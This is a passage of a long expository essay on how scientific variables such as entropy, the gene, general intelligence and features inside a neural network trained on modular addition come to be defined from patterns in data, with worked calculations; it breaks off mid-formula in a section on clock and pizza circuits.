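In December 1902 James Swinburne, president of the Institution of Electrical Engineers, warned in a footnote to his presidential address that most engineers and physicists defined entropy in a way that is correct only for reversible changes. He expected this to settle the matter, but the engineer John Perry attacked him, and Oliver Lodge, Oliver Heaviside, Poincaré and Max Planck joined the argument. In January 1903 the instrument maker Sydney Evershed wrote to *The Electrician* "in despair" with six definitions of entropy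 from the books and journals he had to hand. Today in Science History's *Sydney Evershed Quotes* reprints his list.

| Entropy is … | Evershed's authority | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| the energy that even a perfect engine cannot turn into work | Clausius | This is an energy, in joules. Entropy is in joules per kelvin. |
| the energy that a perfect engine can turn into work | Maxwell, following Tait | This is also an energy, and it falls as entropy rises. |
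| the energy that our imperfect engines do not turn into work | Swinburne | This is also an energy, and it depends on the engine. |
| what stays constant in a gas when no heat enters or leaves | W. Robinson | Entropy rises when gas rushes into an empty vessel, though no heat enters. |
| "thermal weight", with temperature as thermal height | W. Robinson | Falling water keeps its weight, but entropy grows as heat flows down a metal bar. |
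| one factor of heat, temperature being the other | *Engineering* | This holds only for reversible changes. |

Clausius never gave the first definition, though Maxwell had credited him with it. The definition was still in circulation 28 years after Maxwell withdrew it.

Evershed's third entry was unfair to Swinburne, at least as Swinburne explained himself later that year. In *Entropy; or, Thermodynamics from an Engineer's Standpoint*, Swinburne insisted that entropy is not a form of energy. He defined the increase in entropy as the quantity that gives the unavoidable waste when multiplied by the lowest available temperature. Suppose friction turns 10,000 units of work into heat at 1,000 degrees absolute. If the coldest place available is at 500 degrees, an ideal engine can recover half of the work, and 5,000 units are wasted. If it is at 250 degrees, only 2,500 are wasted. The entropy has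 risen by 10 in both cases.

Swinburne was right about irreversible changes, but Clausius's method of calculating along a reversible route already accounted for them. Much of the quarrel was therefore about a condition that textbook writers had left out.

Swinburne also conceded that engineers' entropy diagrams were extremely useful and not seriously wrong. He thought most writers unconsciously abandoned their bad definitions of entropy when they used the diagrams. So people could calculate fairly well with entropy while disagreeing about what it was.

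### Gibbs: entropy as a coordinate

Gibbs, who taught at Yale, treated entropy in the 1870s as a basic property of a substance, like its volume. For small changes in a given amount of a substance,

dU = T dS − p dV.

Temperature is therefore the rate at which energy rises with entropy at fixed volume, and pressure is the rate at which energy falls as volume grows at fixed entropy. One formula for energy in terms of entropy and volume gives both.

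For one mole of the monatomic gas in Clausius's example, the formula is

U = C × V^(−2/3) × e^(2S/3R),

where C is a constant. Its slope along S is 2U/3R. Setting this equal to T gives U = (3/2)RT. Its slope along V, with the sign reversed, is 2U/3V. Setting this equal to p gives pV = RT. Both laws of the gas come from one formula. If we knew only the energy for each temperature and volume, we would have U = (3/2)RT and could not work out the pressure from it.

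Gibbs pictured the formula as a surface, with volume and entropy as horizontal coordinates and energy as the vertical one. Maxwell explained how to read temperatures off a solid model of this surface by standing it in sunlight, with the rays parallel to the plane of entropy and energy, and tracing the edge of the shadow. The slope of the surface is the same all along that line, so the temperature is too.

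The surface also determines when two forms of a substance can exist side by side. Water and steam are in equilibrium when a single flat board can touch the surface at the points for both. The slopes then match, so temperature and pressure are equal. Because it is the same board, the quantity

G = U + pV − TS = H − TS

is also equal for a kilogram of each, where H is the enthalpy. Chemists now call G the Gibbs free energy.

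Few chemists could follow Gibbs. Jensen's *August Horstmann and the Origins of Chemical Thermodynamics* quotes the chemist Wilder Bancroft, who complained in 1926 that "Gibbs wrote in hieroglyphics". According to Bancroft, the only way to find anything new in Gibbs was to discover it independently and then look it up. Many chemists did that, so Gibbs's reputation grew largely after others had rediscovered his results.

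### Why heat could not measure affinity

Chemists wanted to measure *affinity*, the tendency of substances to react. In the 1850s Julius Thomsen in Denmark proposed measuring it by the heat a reaction gives off, which he compared to the effect of a falling weight. Marcellin Berthelot in France later generalized this into the principle that substances, left to themselves, form whatever products release the most heat.

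*Thermodynamic Calculation of Chemical Affinities* (Nernst, 1914) repeats a simple objection made by the German chemist August Horstmann. Many reactions can run in either direction, depending on how much of each substance is present. If such a reaction releases heat in one direction, it must absorb heat in the other, yet it occurs in both.

Some reactions absorb a great deal of heat and still run almost to the end. If someone stirs crystals of barium hydroxide and ammonium chloride together at room temperature, they turn into a slush cold enough to freeze the beaker to a wet board. With one mole of the first and two of the second, modern tables give an enthalpy change of +63.7 kilojoules, which is the heat absorbed. The entropy of the chemicals rises by 0.369 kilojoules per kelvin. At 298 K,

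ΔG = ΔH − TΔS = 63.7 − 298 × 0.369 = −46 kilojoules.

At constant temperature and pressure, a reaction can run by itself only if G falls. This follows from Clausius's law, because the fall in G equals the rise in total entropy multiplied by the temperature. In this example, the surroundings supply 63.7 kilojoules of heat at 298 K and so lose 0.214 kilojoules per kelvin of entropy, while the chemicals gain 0.369. Total entropy therefore rises by 0.155 kilojoules per kelvin, which is the 46-kilojoule fall in G divided by 298 K.

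Defenders of Berthelot's principle could answer that the chemical change itself releases heat, and that the cold comes from physical changes such as the crystals melting. But nobody found a way to measure the two parts separately, as Jensen notes, and using G doesn't require separating them.

The free-energy formula also explains why the old rule worked so often. When a reaction gives off a lot of heat, TΔS is usually small beside ΔH at room temperature, so the heat and the fall in G are nearly equal. Nernst remarked that the rule was right too often to ignore, and he showed where it breaks down with sulphur, which has two crystal forms. When a gram of the high-temperature form turns into the low-temperature form, his formulas for the heat released, U, and the affinity, A, are, in calories,

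U = 1.57 + 0.0000115 T² and A = 1.57 − 0.0000115 T².

At absolute zero the heat released and the affinity are equal. At 300 K the heat is 2.6 and the affinity is 0.5. At about 369 K the heat has risen to 3.1 and the affinity has fallen to zero. Above that temperature the change runs the other way and absorbs heat. Anyone who judged by heat alone would wrongly conclude that the tendency to change grows stronger as the temperature approaches 369 K.

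Horstmann, who had studied under Clausius, already had the solution in 1873. He found the equilibrium of a reaction by locating the point where total entropy stops rising. Jensen shows that Horstmann's condition is equivalent to the modern equation for G. Helmholtz arrived at free energy separately in 1882. In a passage in Information Philosopher's *Helmholtz Free Energy*, he accepted that more heat generally, but not always, goes with stronger affinity.

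Even so, Horstmann hardly used his own equation again, because it contained a term for the disgregation of the substances that he could not measure. Another equation, for how vapour pressure changes with temperature, contained only measurable quantities. Nernst removed the obstacle of the unmeasurable term in 1906 by proposing that A and U have the same slope at absolute zero as well as the same value. A chemist could then calculate affinity from measurements of heat alone.

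He checked this on the reaction in which dry copper sulphate takes up water. The affinity at 0 °C was 4,415 calories per mole from vapour pressures and 4,475 from heat measurements, a difference of less than 1.5 per cent. In the following decades Gilbert Lewis and his colleagues at Berkeley made tables of entropy and free energy widely available, so chemists could look up whether a reaction was possible.

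### Counting arrangements

In 1877 the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann reached entropy without measuring any heat. He counted the ways in which molecules can be arranged without changing anything we can see, such as the pressure or volume of a gas. In Planck's later notation,

S = k ln W,

where W is the number of arrangements and k is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

When a mole of gas doubles its volume at constant temperature, each of its 6.02 × 10²³ molecules has twice as many places to be. W is therefore multiplied by 2 once for every molecule, and the entropy rises by

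1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 6.02 × 10²³ × 0.693 = 5.76 joules per kelvin.

Clausius's method of dividing heat by temperature gives the same number. The gas laws fix the constant k, so nobody can adjust it to make other results agree.

Ice provided a harder test. Chemists can find the entropy of steam by warming ice from near absolute zero until it becomes steam and adding up the heat absorbed divided by the temperature, or by counting the states that a water molecule's spectrum reveals. In the 1930s the first method gave about 3.4 joules per kelvin per mole less than the second. In 1935 Linus Pauling attributed the gap to disorder in the positions of the hydrogen atoms in ice. Each hydrogen atom lies between two oxygen atoms and closer to one of them, and each oxygen atom has exactly two hydrogens close by. These rules still allow about 1.5 arrangements per molecule, which gives an entropy of R ln 1.5,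 or 3.37 joules per kelvin per mole. Ice keeps this disorder as it cools, so measurements of heat miss it.

Boltzmann's approach also weakened the second law. Ten molecules moving freely in a box will all be in the left half about once in every 1,024 looks, which briefly lowers the entropy. Nobody will ever see this with a mole of gas, but it is not impossible. Clausius resisted such ideas, but Tait complained that Poincaré had left out the law's real, statistical basis.

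### Entropy from what can become what

In 1999 Elliott Lieb and Jakob Yngvason derived entropy without using heat, temperature or atoms. They started from one relation between states, in which X can *reach* Y if some process, however violent, turns X into Y and changes nothing else except the height of a weight.

*Deep learning of thermodynamic laws from microscopic dynamics* (Kuroyanagi and Yuge, 2025) is about a neural network that learned an entropy, and it summarizes the assumptions. Every state can reach itself. If X can reach Y and Y can reach Z, then X can reach Z. Two systems can change side by side, and a change that is possible for one kilogram of a substance is possible for two. Splitting a body and rejoining it doesn't affect which states it can reach, and neither does the presence of a speck of dust. Finally, for any two states of the same system, at least one can reach the other.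 Lieb and Yngvason derived this last statement from further assumptions.

To measure the entropy of water at 50 °C this way, take ice-cold water as 0 and water at 100 °C as 1. Then ask how much of a kilogram can start out hot, with the rest ice-cold, if the whole is to end at 50 °C. With 500 grams of each, mixing is enough. With 539 grams hot and 461 cold, an ideal engine running between them can raise a weight and leave everything at exactly 50 °C. With 600 grams hot, mixing gives 60 °C, the ideal engine gets down to about 56 °C, and no permitted process reaches 50 °C. The entropy is therefore 0.539. Clausius's formula gives the same value:

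ln(323/273) ÷ ln(373/273) = 0.539.

Lieb and Yngvason proved that, apart from the choice of unit and zero, only one quantity never falls in such processes, adds up over separate bodies and ranks all the states correctly. No such argument favors Hempel's hage, which is height times age, over height squared times age. But Lieb and Yngvason's proof covers only equilibrium states, and the strong claim that any two states are comparable needs support from experiments.

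### Was caloric really entropy?

Carnot compared heat in an engine to falling water, with as much leaving the engine as entering it. This is false of energy but true of entropy in an ideal engine, as Herrmann and Pohlig report that Wilhelm Ostwald pointed out in 1908. In 1911 the British physicist Hugh Callendar argued that, in justice to Carnot, physicists should call entropy "caloric". They could then define it by an equation that "any schoolboy could understand", in which the work done by an ideal engine equals caloric times the fall in temperature. For example, an ideal engine that takes in 200 joules of heat at 600 K takes in one-third of a joule per kelvin of entropy. If it releases that entropy at 300 K, the fall in temperature is 300 K and the engine does 100 joules of work, as Clausius's theory requires.

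Herrmann and Pohlig agree with Callendar. They list what people expect of an amount of heat: bodies contain it, adding it usually warms them, it flows from hot to cold, and friction produces more of it. Of the quantities they compare, only entropy meets every requirement. But the friction requirement excludes any conserved quantity from the start, and Lavoisier, who held that nothing creates caloric, would not have accepted it.

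We can test the proposal on the experiment that supporters of caloric trusted most. When we mix a kilogram of water at 100 °C with a kilogram at 0 °C, the hot water loses 209 kilojoules of heat and the cold water gains the same amount, as the caloric theory requires. But the hot water loses 602 joules per kelvin of entropy, while the cold water gains 704.

Caloric therefore had properties of both quantities. In mixing experiments it behaved like energy (strictly, enthalpy), and in Carnot's engine it behaved like entropy. Laplace's calculation of the speed of sound also works if caloric is entropy. Calorimeters measured changes in enthalpy, but theorists assumed that the quantity being measured also had a property that only entropy has. No calorimeter reading blended the two quantities the way a wind chill figure blends temperature and wind speed.

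The philosopher Hasok Chang doubts that much of the caloric theory survives. In *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents* (2003), he answered Stathis Psillos, who had argued that the theory's successes never depended on heat being a material fluid. Chang pointed out that the theory's supporters explained why heated bodies expand and why heat spreads by saying that caloric particles repel each other. These explanations were central to the theory's appeal, and physicists later rejected them. The measured specific and latent heats survived, but they do not depend on what heat is.

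Callendar's proposal holds for Carnot's equation but not for most of what people did with caloric. It also relies on hindsight, because Carnot had no way to tell which of caloric's properties belonged together.

### Does entropy depend on us?

A partition separates two gases, one mole each, at the same temperature and pressure. If the gases differ, removing the partition lets each spread into twice its volume, and the entropy rises by 2 × 5.76, or about 11.5 joules per kelvin. If they are the same gas, the entropy does not rise, since putting the partition back restores the original state. Gibbs noticed that the increase does not depend on how much the gases differ, so even the slightest difference gives the full amount. This has become known as the *Gibbs paradox*.

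In *The Gibbs Paradox* (1992), the American physicist Edwin Jaynes imagined that argon comes in two kinds that nobody can tell apart. Physicists who mix them will say that the entropy has not changed, and none of their experiments will contradict this. Then someone discovers a material, "whifnium", that lets only one kind through. With the right barriers, each kind can now push a piston as it expands into the other's space. At 300 K this yields up to 3,458 joules of work, so the entropy of mixing is now 11.5 joules per kelvin. The earlier physicists' answer was still correct for the processes they could carry out.

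Jaynes concluded that the entropy of a sample of gas depends on which variables the experimenters measure and control, so the sample has no single entropy of its own. He imagined a substance, whifnium, that dissolves only one of two kinds of argon that otherwise seem identical. If someone used whifnium in secret, everyone else would see heat turn entirely into work, in apparent violation of the second law.

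Chemists already make choices like this. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, and chemists usually leave the entropy of that mixing out of their calculations because it is practically the same before and after a reaction. Calculations for an enrichment plant must include it because it sets the minimum work needed to separate the isotopes, which is 105 joules per mole for full separation at 300 K.

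This rules out the kind of realism in which every body has one entropy however we describe it, but it doesn't make entropy a matter of opinion. Once people have chosen which variables to control, they have to measure the entropy and can get it wrong. The choice can also be tested. If it leaves out a variable that matters, someone who can control that variable will get more work out of the gas than the calculated entropy allows.

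## The gene and general intelligence: two constructs inferred from patterns in data

Black and Joule had thermometers, but the first people to reason about genes and general intelligence had only patterns in numbers, such as counts of peas and correlations between school marks. They could not point to anything corresponding in a cell or a brain. Geneticists later found the physical gene and had to divide the concept, while psychologists still disagree about whether general intelligence is one thing.

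### Mendel's ratios

Gregor Mendel's *Experiments on Plant Hybrids* (1866) reported years of crosses between pea plants that differed in seven clear-cut traits. When he crossed plants with round seeds and plants with wrinkled seeds, all the resulting seeds were round. The plants he grew from these seeds fertilized themselves and bore 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. The ratios for the other six traits were between 2.82 and 3.16 to 1, and Mendel saw no intermediate forms.

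He then grew plants from the round seeds. Of 565 plants, 193 bore only round seeds and 372 bore both kinds, again in a ratio of about 3 to 1. So there were two sorts of round seed, which looked alike but had different descendants.

Both ratios follow from the assumption that each plant receives one factor, either A or a, from each parent, and that a single A is enough to make a seed round. Half of a hybrid's egg cells and half of its pollen cells carry A, and the rest carry a. The four equally likely combinations are AA, Aa, aA and aa. Three of them give round seeds, and one of those three breeds true.

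If seed shape and seed colour each have their own pair of factors, and the two pairs separate independently, the four combinations of shape and colour should occur in the ratio 9:3:3:1. For 556 seeds, that means about 313, 104, 104 and 35. Mendel counted 315, 108, 101 and 32.

Some of Mendel's counts are suspiciously close to his predictions. For five characters, he decided whether a plant was a hybrid by growing ten of its seeds. A hybrid has a chance of (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6 per cent, of producing ten offspring that all show the dominant form, and Mendel would then have mistaken it for a true-breeding plant. The statistician Ronald Fisher pointed out in 1936 that Mendel should therefore have found about 63 hybrids per hundred plants tested. His six trials average 66.5, much closer to his expected two-thirds. Statisticians still argue about the reason, but many breeders have obtained the 3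 to 1 ratio since 1900, so the theory does not depend on whether Mendel and his assistants reported their counts honestly.

In *Mendel's terminology and notation reveal his understanding of genetics*, Ellis and van Dijk (2023) stress that Mendel did not say what the factors were made of or where in the plant to find them. His calculation required only that the factors come out of a hybrid unblended.

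### A word without a hypothesis, and a map

The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909. He shortened it from "pangen", an earlier name for a supposed particle of heredity (Liu 2026, *100 years of the theory of the gene*), but he did not want the new word to imply such a particle. *Queer Genes*, a paper on genetic studies of sexuality, quotes him in translation calling the word "completely free from any hypothesis". The geneticist Portin describes Johannsen's genes as calculating units.

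Critics complained that geneticists merely restated their facts as factors and then adjusted the numbers to fit. The objection was reasonable while genes explained little more than the inheritance ratios they were inferred from. It became much weaker once genes were found to have positions on chromosomes, which nobody had assumed in order to explain the ratios in peas.

Thomas Hunt Morgan's group in New York had found that some genes of the fruit fly tend to be inherited together. Morgan supposed that such genes lie on the same chromosome, a threadlike body in the cell nucleus. Paired chromosomes sometimes exchange segments, a process he called crossing over, and an exchange is more likely to separate two genes that are far apart. In 1911 his student Alfred Sturtevant realized that the percentage of flies in which two genes had separated could serve as the distance between them. If the distances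 from gene A to gene B and from B to gene C add up to the distance from A to C, then B lies between A and C. According to Caltech, Sturtevant showed Morgan a map of the genes the next morning.

Sturtevant's 1913 map covered six genes on one chromosome, two of which he could not separate. The genes for yellow body and white eyes separated in 1.0 per cent of flies, and those for white eyes and vermilion eyes in 29.7 per cent. Yellow body and vermilion eyes should therefore separate in 30.7 per cent, and he measured 32.2. Over long distances, the sums were much too high. The shorter steps between yellow body and rudimentary wings added up to 57.6 units, but those two genes separated in fewer than 38 per cent of flies.

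Double crossovers explain the shortfall, because a second exchange between two genes puts them back together. If r₁ and r₂ are the chances of separation in two neighbouring segments, and exchanges in one do not affect the other, the genes at the outer ends separate only when exactly one segment recombines:

r = r₁ + r₂ − 2r₁r₂.

This gives 2.96 per cent for segments of 1 and 2 per cent, almost the simple sum, but 42 per cent for two segments of 30 per cent, well below the sum of 60. Geneticists now convert frequencies into distances with formulas that allow for such cases, as *Predicting recombination frequency from map distance* explains.

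Sturtevant's map could have failed, because the measured frequencies might not have fitted any line. Five positions on a line have only four gaps between them but form ten pairs, so most of the frequencies tested the map.

Even so, *The Roots of Bioinformatics* describes the gene of this period as a conceptual tool in practice, whatever geneticists believed about its physical basis. Morgan said in his 1934 Nobel lecture that it made no difference to genetic experiments whether the gene was a hypothetical unit or a material particle. He guessed, wrongly, that it was a protein particle about 0.2 microns across. Geneticists did not have to change their existing gene maps when Oswald Avery and his colleagues found in 1944 that DNA could carry hereditary traits from one bacterium to another.

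By then biologists had also seen the exchanges between chromosomes. In 1931 Harriet Creighton and Barbara McClintock used maize with a chromosome that looked unusual at both ends. When genes on that chromosome had recombined, the two unusual ends had separated too.

### Benzer divides the gene

Until the 1940s, geneticists treated the gene as the smallest unit of transmission, recombination, mutation and function, according to Portin. Breeders of flies and peas had little reason to separate these four units, because crossing over inside a gene is so rare. *Fine Structure of a Genetic Region in Bacteriophage* (1955) points out that finding no crossing over among a limited number of offspring only puts an upper limit on the distance between two mutations.

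Seymour Benzer, a physicist who had turned to biology, avoided this problem by using T4, a virus that infects bacteria. The standard virus multiplies in two strains of bacteria, B and K. Mutants damaged in a small region called rII multiply in B but not in K. *On the Topology of the Genetic Fine Structure* (Benzer, 1959) describes two tests on such mutants.

In the recombination test, he infected B with two mutants at once and spread their offspring on K, where only standard viruses can grow. A standard virus appears if the two mutants are damaged in different places and recombination joins their undamaged parts. The test can detect one standard virus among a hundred million others and is sensitive enough to distinguish mutations in neighbouring nucleotides, the units of the DNA chain.

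In the function test, Benzer infected K with both mutants. The viruses multiply if the mutants lack different functions, because each supplies the one the other lacks, but not if they lack the same function. As a control, he put both mutations into one virus and added a standard one, and this combination always multiplied. Apart from a few that lacked both functions, the mutants fell into two groups, A and B. Nearly every pair from different groups multiplied, and pairs from the same group did not. Benzer called each unit of function a *cistron*.

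The two tests can give opposite results. Mutants r164 and r638 are damaged at places so close together that they very rarely recombine, yet they grow well together in K because they belong to different cistrons. Mutants r164 and r168 recombine in most of the B cells they infect together, but they fail in K because they belong to the same cistron. The units of mutation and recombination can be as small as one nucleotide pair, while the two cistrons are roughly 2,200 and 900 pairs long.

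Benzer also checked whether the parts inside the region lie on a line, as genes do on a chromosome. Distances do not add reliably at this scale, so he tested only whether the damaged stretches in two mutants overlap, in which case the pair can never produce a standard virus. He sorted 145 mutants this way, and all of them fit on one line. A single result inconsistent with a line would have forced him to consider a branched structure.

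The gene was a real variable both before and after Benzer's work. A pea breeder can still predict seed shapes from the alleles A and a alone, because the parts of a gene almost never separate in her crosses. Only someone who can examine millions of offspring or damage one part at a time will see the parts act separately. A variable can therefore determine every effect studied so far and still need to be divided when a finer experiment becomes possible.

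### Spearman's single factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. He measured this with correlations, which are 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 when they have no such relation. At one preparatory school he gave these figures:

| | French | English | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
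| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| English | | | 0.64 |

Even the ability to tell musical pitches apart correlated at 0.66 with performance in classics. Psychologists have since found that scores on almost all mental tests correlate positively with one another.

Spearman explained this with one general factor, *g*, which affects every test, and a separate factor for each test. With scores on a standard scale,

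score on test i = aᵢ × g + sᵢ,

where aᵢ, the *loading*, measures how strongly the test depends on g, and sᵢ is specific to that test. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For any four tests it follows that

r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄ = r₁₄ × r₂₃,

because each product contains the same four loadings. For the four subjects in the table the products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which is fairly close for one small school.

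Four loadings have to reproduce six correlations, so the data could have contradicted Spearman, as they could have contradicted Sturtevant. Data from larger sets of tests did partly contradict him. For example, vocabulary and reading correlate more strongly than their loadings on g predict. Most psychologists now add narrower factors for verbal, spatial and other abilities and place g above them. The general factor, g, typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variation in scores.

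### Thomson's counterexample

In 1916 the educational psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to generate artificial test scores. He built them from many independent parts, with no general factor, and their correlations still showed the pattern that Spearman had attributed to general intelligence.

His argument is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose the mind has 10,000 small abilities, all independent and equally variable, and each test adds up a random selection of them. Test 1 uses 6,400, a share of 0.64, and test 2 uses 3,600, a share of 0.36. On average they have 0.64 × 0.36 × 10,000 = 2,304 abilities in common. The correlation is the number in common divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

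2,304 ÷ √(6,400 × 3,600) = 0.48.

In general, two tests with shares p₁ and p₂ correlate at √(p₁p₂). A third test with a share of 0.25 correlates at 0.40 with the first test and 0.30 with the second. One factor with loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 reproduces all three correlations exactly, although the model contains no single cause.

Three tests are too few to prove much, since three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. But a fourth test with a share of 0.16 passes Spearman's own check. Its correlations with the others are 0.32, 0.24 and 0.20, and

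0.48 × 0.20 = 0.40 × 0.24 = 0.32 × 0.30 = 0.096.

The factor in this example corresponds to the sum of all 10,000 abilities. Test 1 correlates with that sum at 6,400 ÷ √(6,400 × 10,000) = 0.8, which equals its loading. The sum is useful because it predicts performance on every test, but it is a mixture. Two people with the same sum can have quite different abilities, and practice that improves one ability helps only with the tests that use it.

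So a decomposition can fit the data perfectly even if its components are not causes, and this includes decompositions of a neural network's activations. More than one decomposition can also fit the same data. In the 1930s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone described correlations like Spearman's with several "primary" abilities instead of g, and any such set of factors can be rotated into another that fits equally well.

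### The case for a common cause

Arthur Jensen, an American psychologist who defended g for decades, used digit repetition as evidence against Thomson. Repeating a list of digits backwards depends on g considerably more than repeating it forwards, although the digits are the same. Jensen took this to mean that g reflects how much mental processing a task demands, not how many bits of knowledge or skill two tests share. A follower of Thomson can reply that reversing the list uses more abilities. That may be true, but nobody has counted them, and the theory is hard to refute if its supporters decide what share of abilities each test uses after seeing the correlations.

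Defenders also point out that different sets of tests yield the same g. Wendy Johnson and colleagues gave three separate batteries to 436 adults and reported in 2004 that the general factors correlated at 0.99 or higher. Black's two methods gave nearly the same latent heat, which was good evidence for a single quantity. The agreement between test batteries is less informative, because they would agree just as well under Thomson's model, in which the general factor of every battery is the same sum.

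Genetic evidence has a similar weakness. Javier de la Fuente and colleagues found in 2021 that one factor accounted for an average of 58 per cent of the genetic variation in seven cognitive tests. This shows that much of the genetic influence on different abilities is shared. But this shared influence comes from a very large number of DNA differences with tiny effects, so the finding does not identify one cause in the brain.

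General factor scores are useful for predicting school results. In a study of more than 70,000 English children, Ian Deary and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between g at age 11 and overall examination results at 16. Thomson could have accepted this finding, because school examinations draw on many abilities. Later, in 2009, Deary, David Bartholomew and Martin Lawn concluded that researchers cannot decide between Spearman's model and Thomson's from correlations between test scores.

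### Mutualism and process overlap

Two newer theories do without a single cause but say more than Thomson did about what produces the correlations.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed *mutualism* in 2006. In their model abilities start out unrelated and help each other grow, as when a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn to reason, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out new words. In a simple version with two abilities, each ends up at the level it would have reached alone plus a fraction m of the other:

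x₁ = K₁ + m x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + m x₁.

If K₁ and K₂ are unrelated and equally variable, x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 2m/(1 + m²). Even m = 0.2 gives 0.38. Rogier Kievit and colleagues found some support for such mutual effects in 2017, when they tested 785 adolescents and young adults twice. Those who began with better vocabulary gained more in reasoning, and those who began with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. One would also expect mutual effects to strengthen the correlations as children grow, but Gilles Gignac reported in 2014 that the general factor is about as strong in small children as in adults.

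Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's *process overlap theory* (2016) is closer to Thomson's. Every test uses some processes particular to its subject and some general ones, such as holding information in mind and controlling attention. The general processes act as a bottleneck, so someone who knows every word in a long verbal puzzle will still fail it if she cannot keep the parts in mind. This explains why tests that strain working memory tend to have high loadings on g, which Thomson's random selection does not explain. Kovacs and Conway regard g as a summary of the overlapping processes, not as something that exists in the mind. A defender of g might answer that a few processes used in nearly every test are close to being a common cause.

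Psychologists thus agree on the correlations but not on what causes them. More data of the same kind may not settle the disagreement, partly because the concept of general intelligence influences which data they collect. Dubova and Goldstone (2023), in *Carving joints into nature*, warn that scientists measure most carefully what their existing concepts pick out, and can then mistake the results for independent support for those concepts. For example, when test designers drop questions that correlate poorly with the rest of an intelligence test, they make the general factor look stronger. Such selection cannot fully explain the correlations, though, because Spearman found them in ordinary school marks.

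Interventions are more promising because the theories predict different results. If g is one cause, anything that raises it should raise every test score in proportion to that test's loading on g. In 2015, Stuart Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Deary examined the effect of schooling using data from about 1,100 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took several more at around 70. People with more years of education did better in old age than their childhood scores predicted, but the pattern fitted gains in particular skills better than a rise in g. Schooling was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the participants may have contributed. Even if schooling does not change g, something else might.

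Benzer could damage a virus at one point after another and see which functions failed together, but psychologists cannot do this to healthy people. Brain injuries and years of schooling rarely change only one mental process.

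## Three network variables that became clear once the right description was found

Unlike psychologists, researchers who study neural networks can intervene on any part of the system, but it is hard to know which combinations of activations to change. In three small, closely studied networks, the activations looked complicated under the obvious description but simple under another.

### Adding numbers on a circle

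*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that adds two numbers modulo 113, so the answer is the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7.

The network was a small transformer, the type behind current language models. In a transformer, attention heads combine information from different positions in the input, and layers of neurons process the result. This one had a single layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call such a late jump *grokking*.

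It was hard to see from the neurons how the network did this. One of them follows a wave that goes through 42 full cycles as an input runs from 0 to 112. At the inputs 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, such a wave has the values 1, −0.69, −0.04, 0.75 and −1.00, which look like noise when listed.

Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were at all strong in the activations for the input numbers, and the rest of the network used only five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

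A wave turns each number into a position on a circle, and adding two numbers then means adding two angles. This is easiest to follow on a clock face, where addition is modulo 12 and each hour is 30 degrees. To add 5 and 9, we need the angles 150° and 270°. The angle-addition formulas give

cos(150° + 270°) = cos 150° cos 270° − sin 150° sin 270° = (−0.87 × 0) − (0.5 × −1) = 0.5

sin(150° + 270°) = sin 150° cos 270° + cos 150° sin 270° = (0.5 × 0) + (−0.87 × −1) = 0.87.

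The angle with this cosine and sine is 60°, or 2 o'clock. To choose an answer, the network gives every candidate c a score. On the clock face the score is

cos(2π(a + b − c)/12) = 0.5 × cos(30° × c) + 0.87 × sin(30° × c).

It is 1 for c = 2, 0.87 for c = 1 and c = 3, 0.5 for c = 0 and c = 4, and −1 for c = 8, which is opposite 2 on the clock.

One slow wave would not be enough for 113 numbers, because the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network uses five waves of different frequencies, and if they count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and its neighbours about −2.

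One can write any table of activations as a sum of waves, so the fact that waves fit is not evidence in itself. The evidence is that so few waves are needed, and that they fit in such detail. A single frequency accounts for most of the behaviour of 433 of the 512 neurons. The angle-addition formula also requires its two products to have equal weight and opposite signs. Along one direction in the neurons' activations, Nanda and colleagues found

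44.6 × cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 × sin(wa) sin(wb),

where w is 2π × 14/113. Training could have set these two weights to anything, and it is hard to see why they would be so nearly equal unless the network uses the formula.

The researchers then removed or replaced parts of the calculation and measured the *loss*, which is lower when the network gives the right answer a higher probability. Guessing at random gives a loss of 4.73.

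| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with the waves fitted to them | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five key frequencies in the final scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only ten directions in the neurons, a cosine and a sine for each frequency | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing everything except the key frequencies slightly improved the network's performance, so the rest of its activity was not helping. The network did worse than guessing without the ten directions.

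The waves also explained the late jump in accuracy. Nanda and colleagues tracked the network's method during training by measuring how well the network would do with only the key frequencies and then without them. The method developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while accuracy on new sums was still low. Accuracy jumped only later, when the network lost what it had memorized.

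Other researchers have since found the same structure. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) trained networks on modular arithmetic in several artificial languages. Within each language, five wave components of the neurons' activations were necessary and sufficient to preserve the network's answers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how such waves emerge from random starting weights through a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which frequencies that happen to start with an advantage come to dominate.

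### Clocks, pizzas and helices

Later work has kept the circles but disputed how networks combine them. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that some networks do not add the angles at all. They average the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. For 5 and 9 on the clock face, the midpoint lies in the direction of 7 o'clock, halfway out from the centre. Doubling its angle of 210° gives 420°, which is again 60°, or 2 o'clock. The score becomes

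|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

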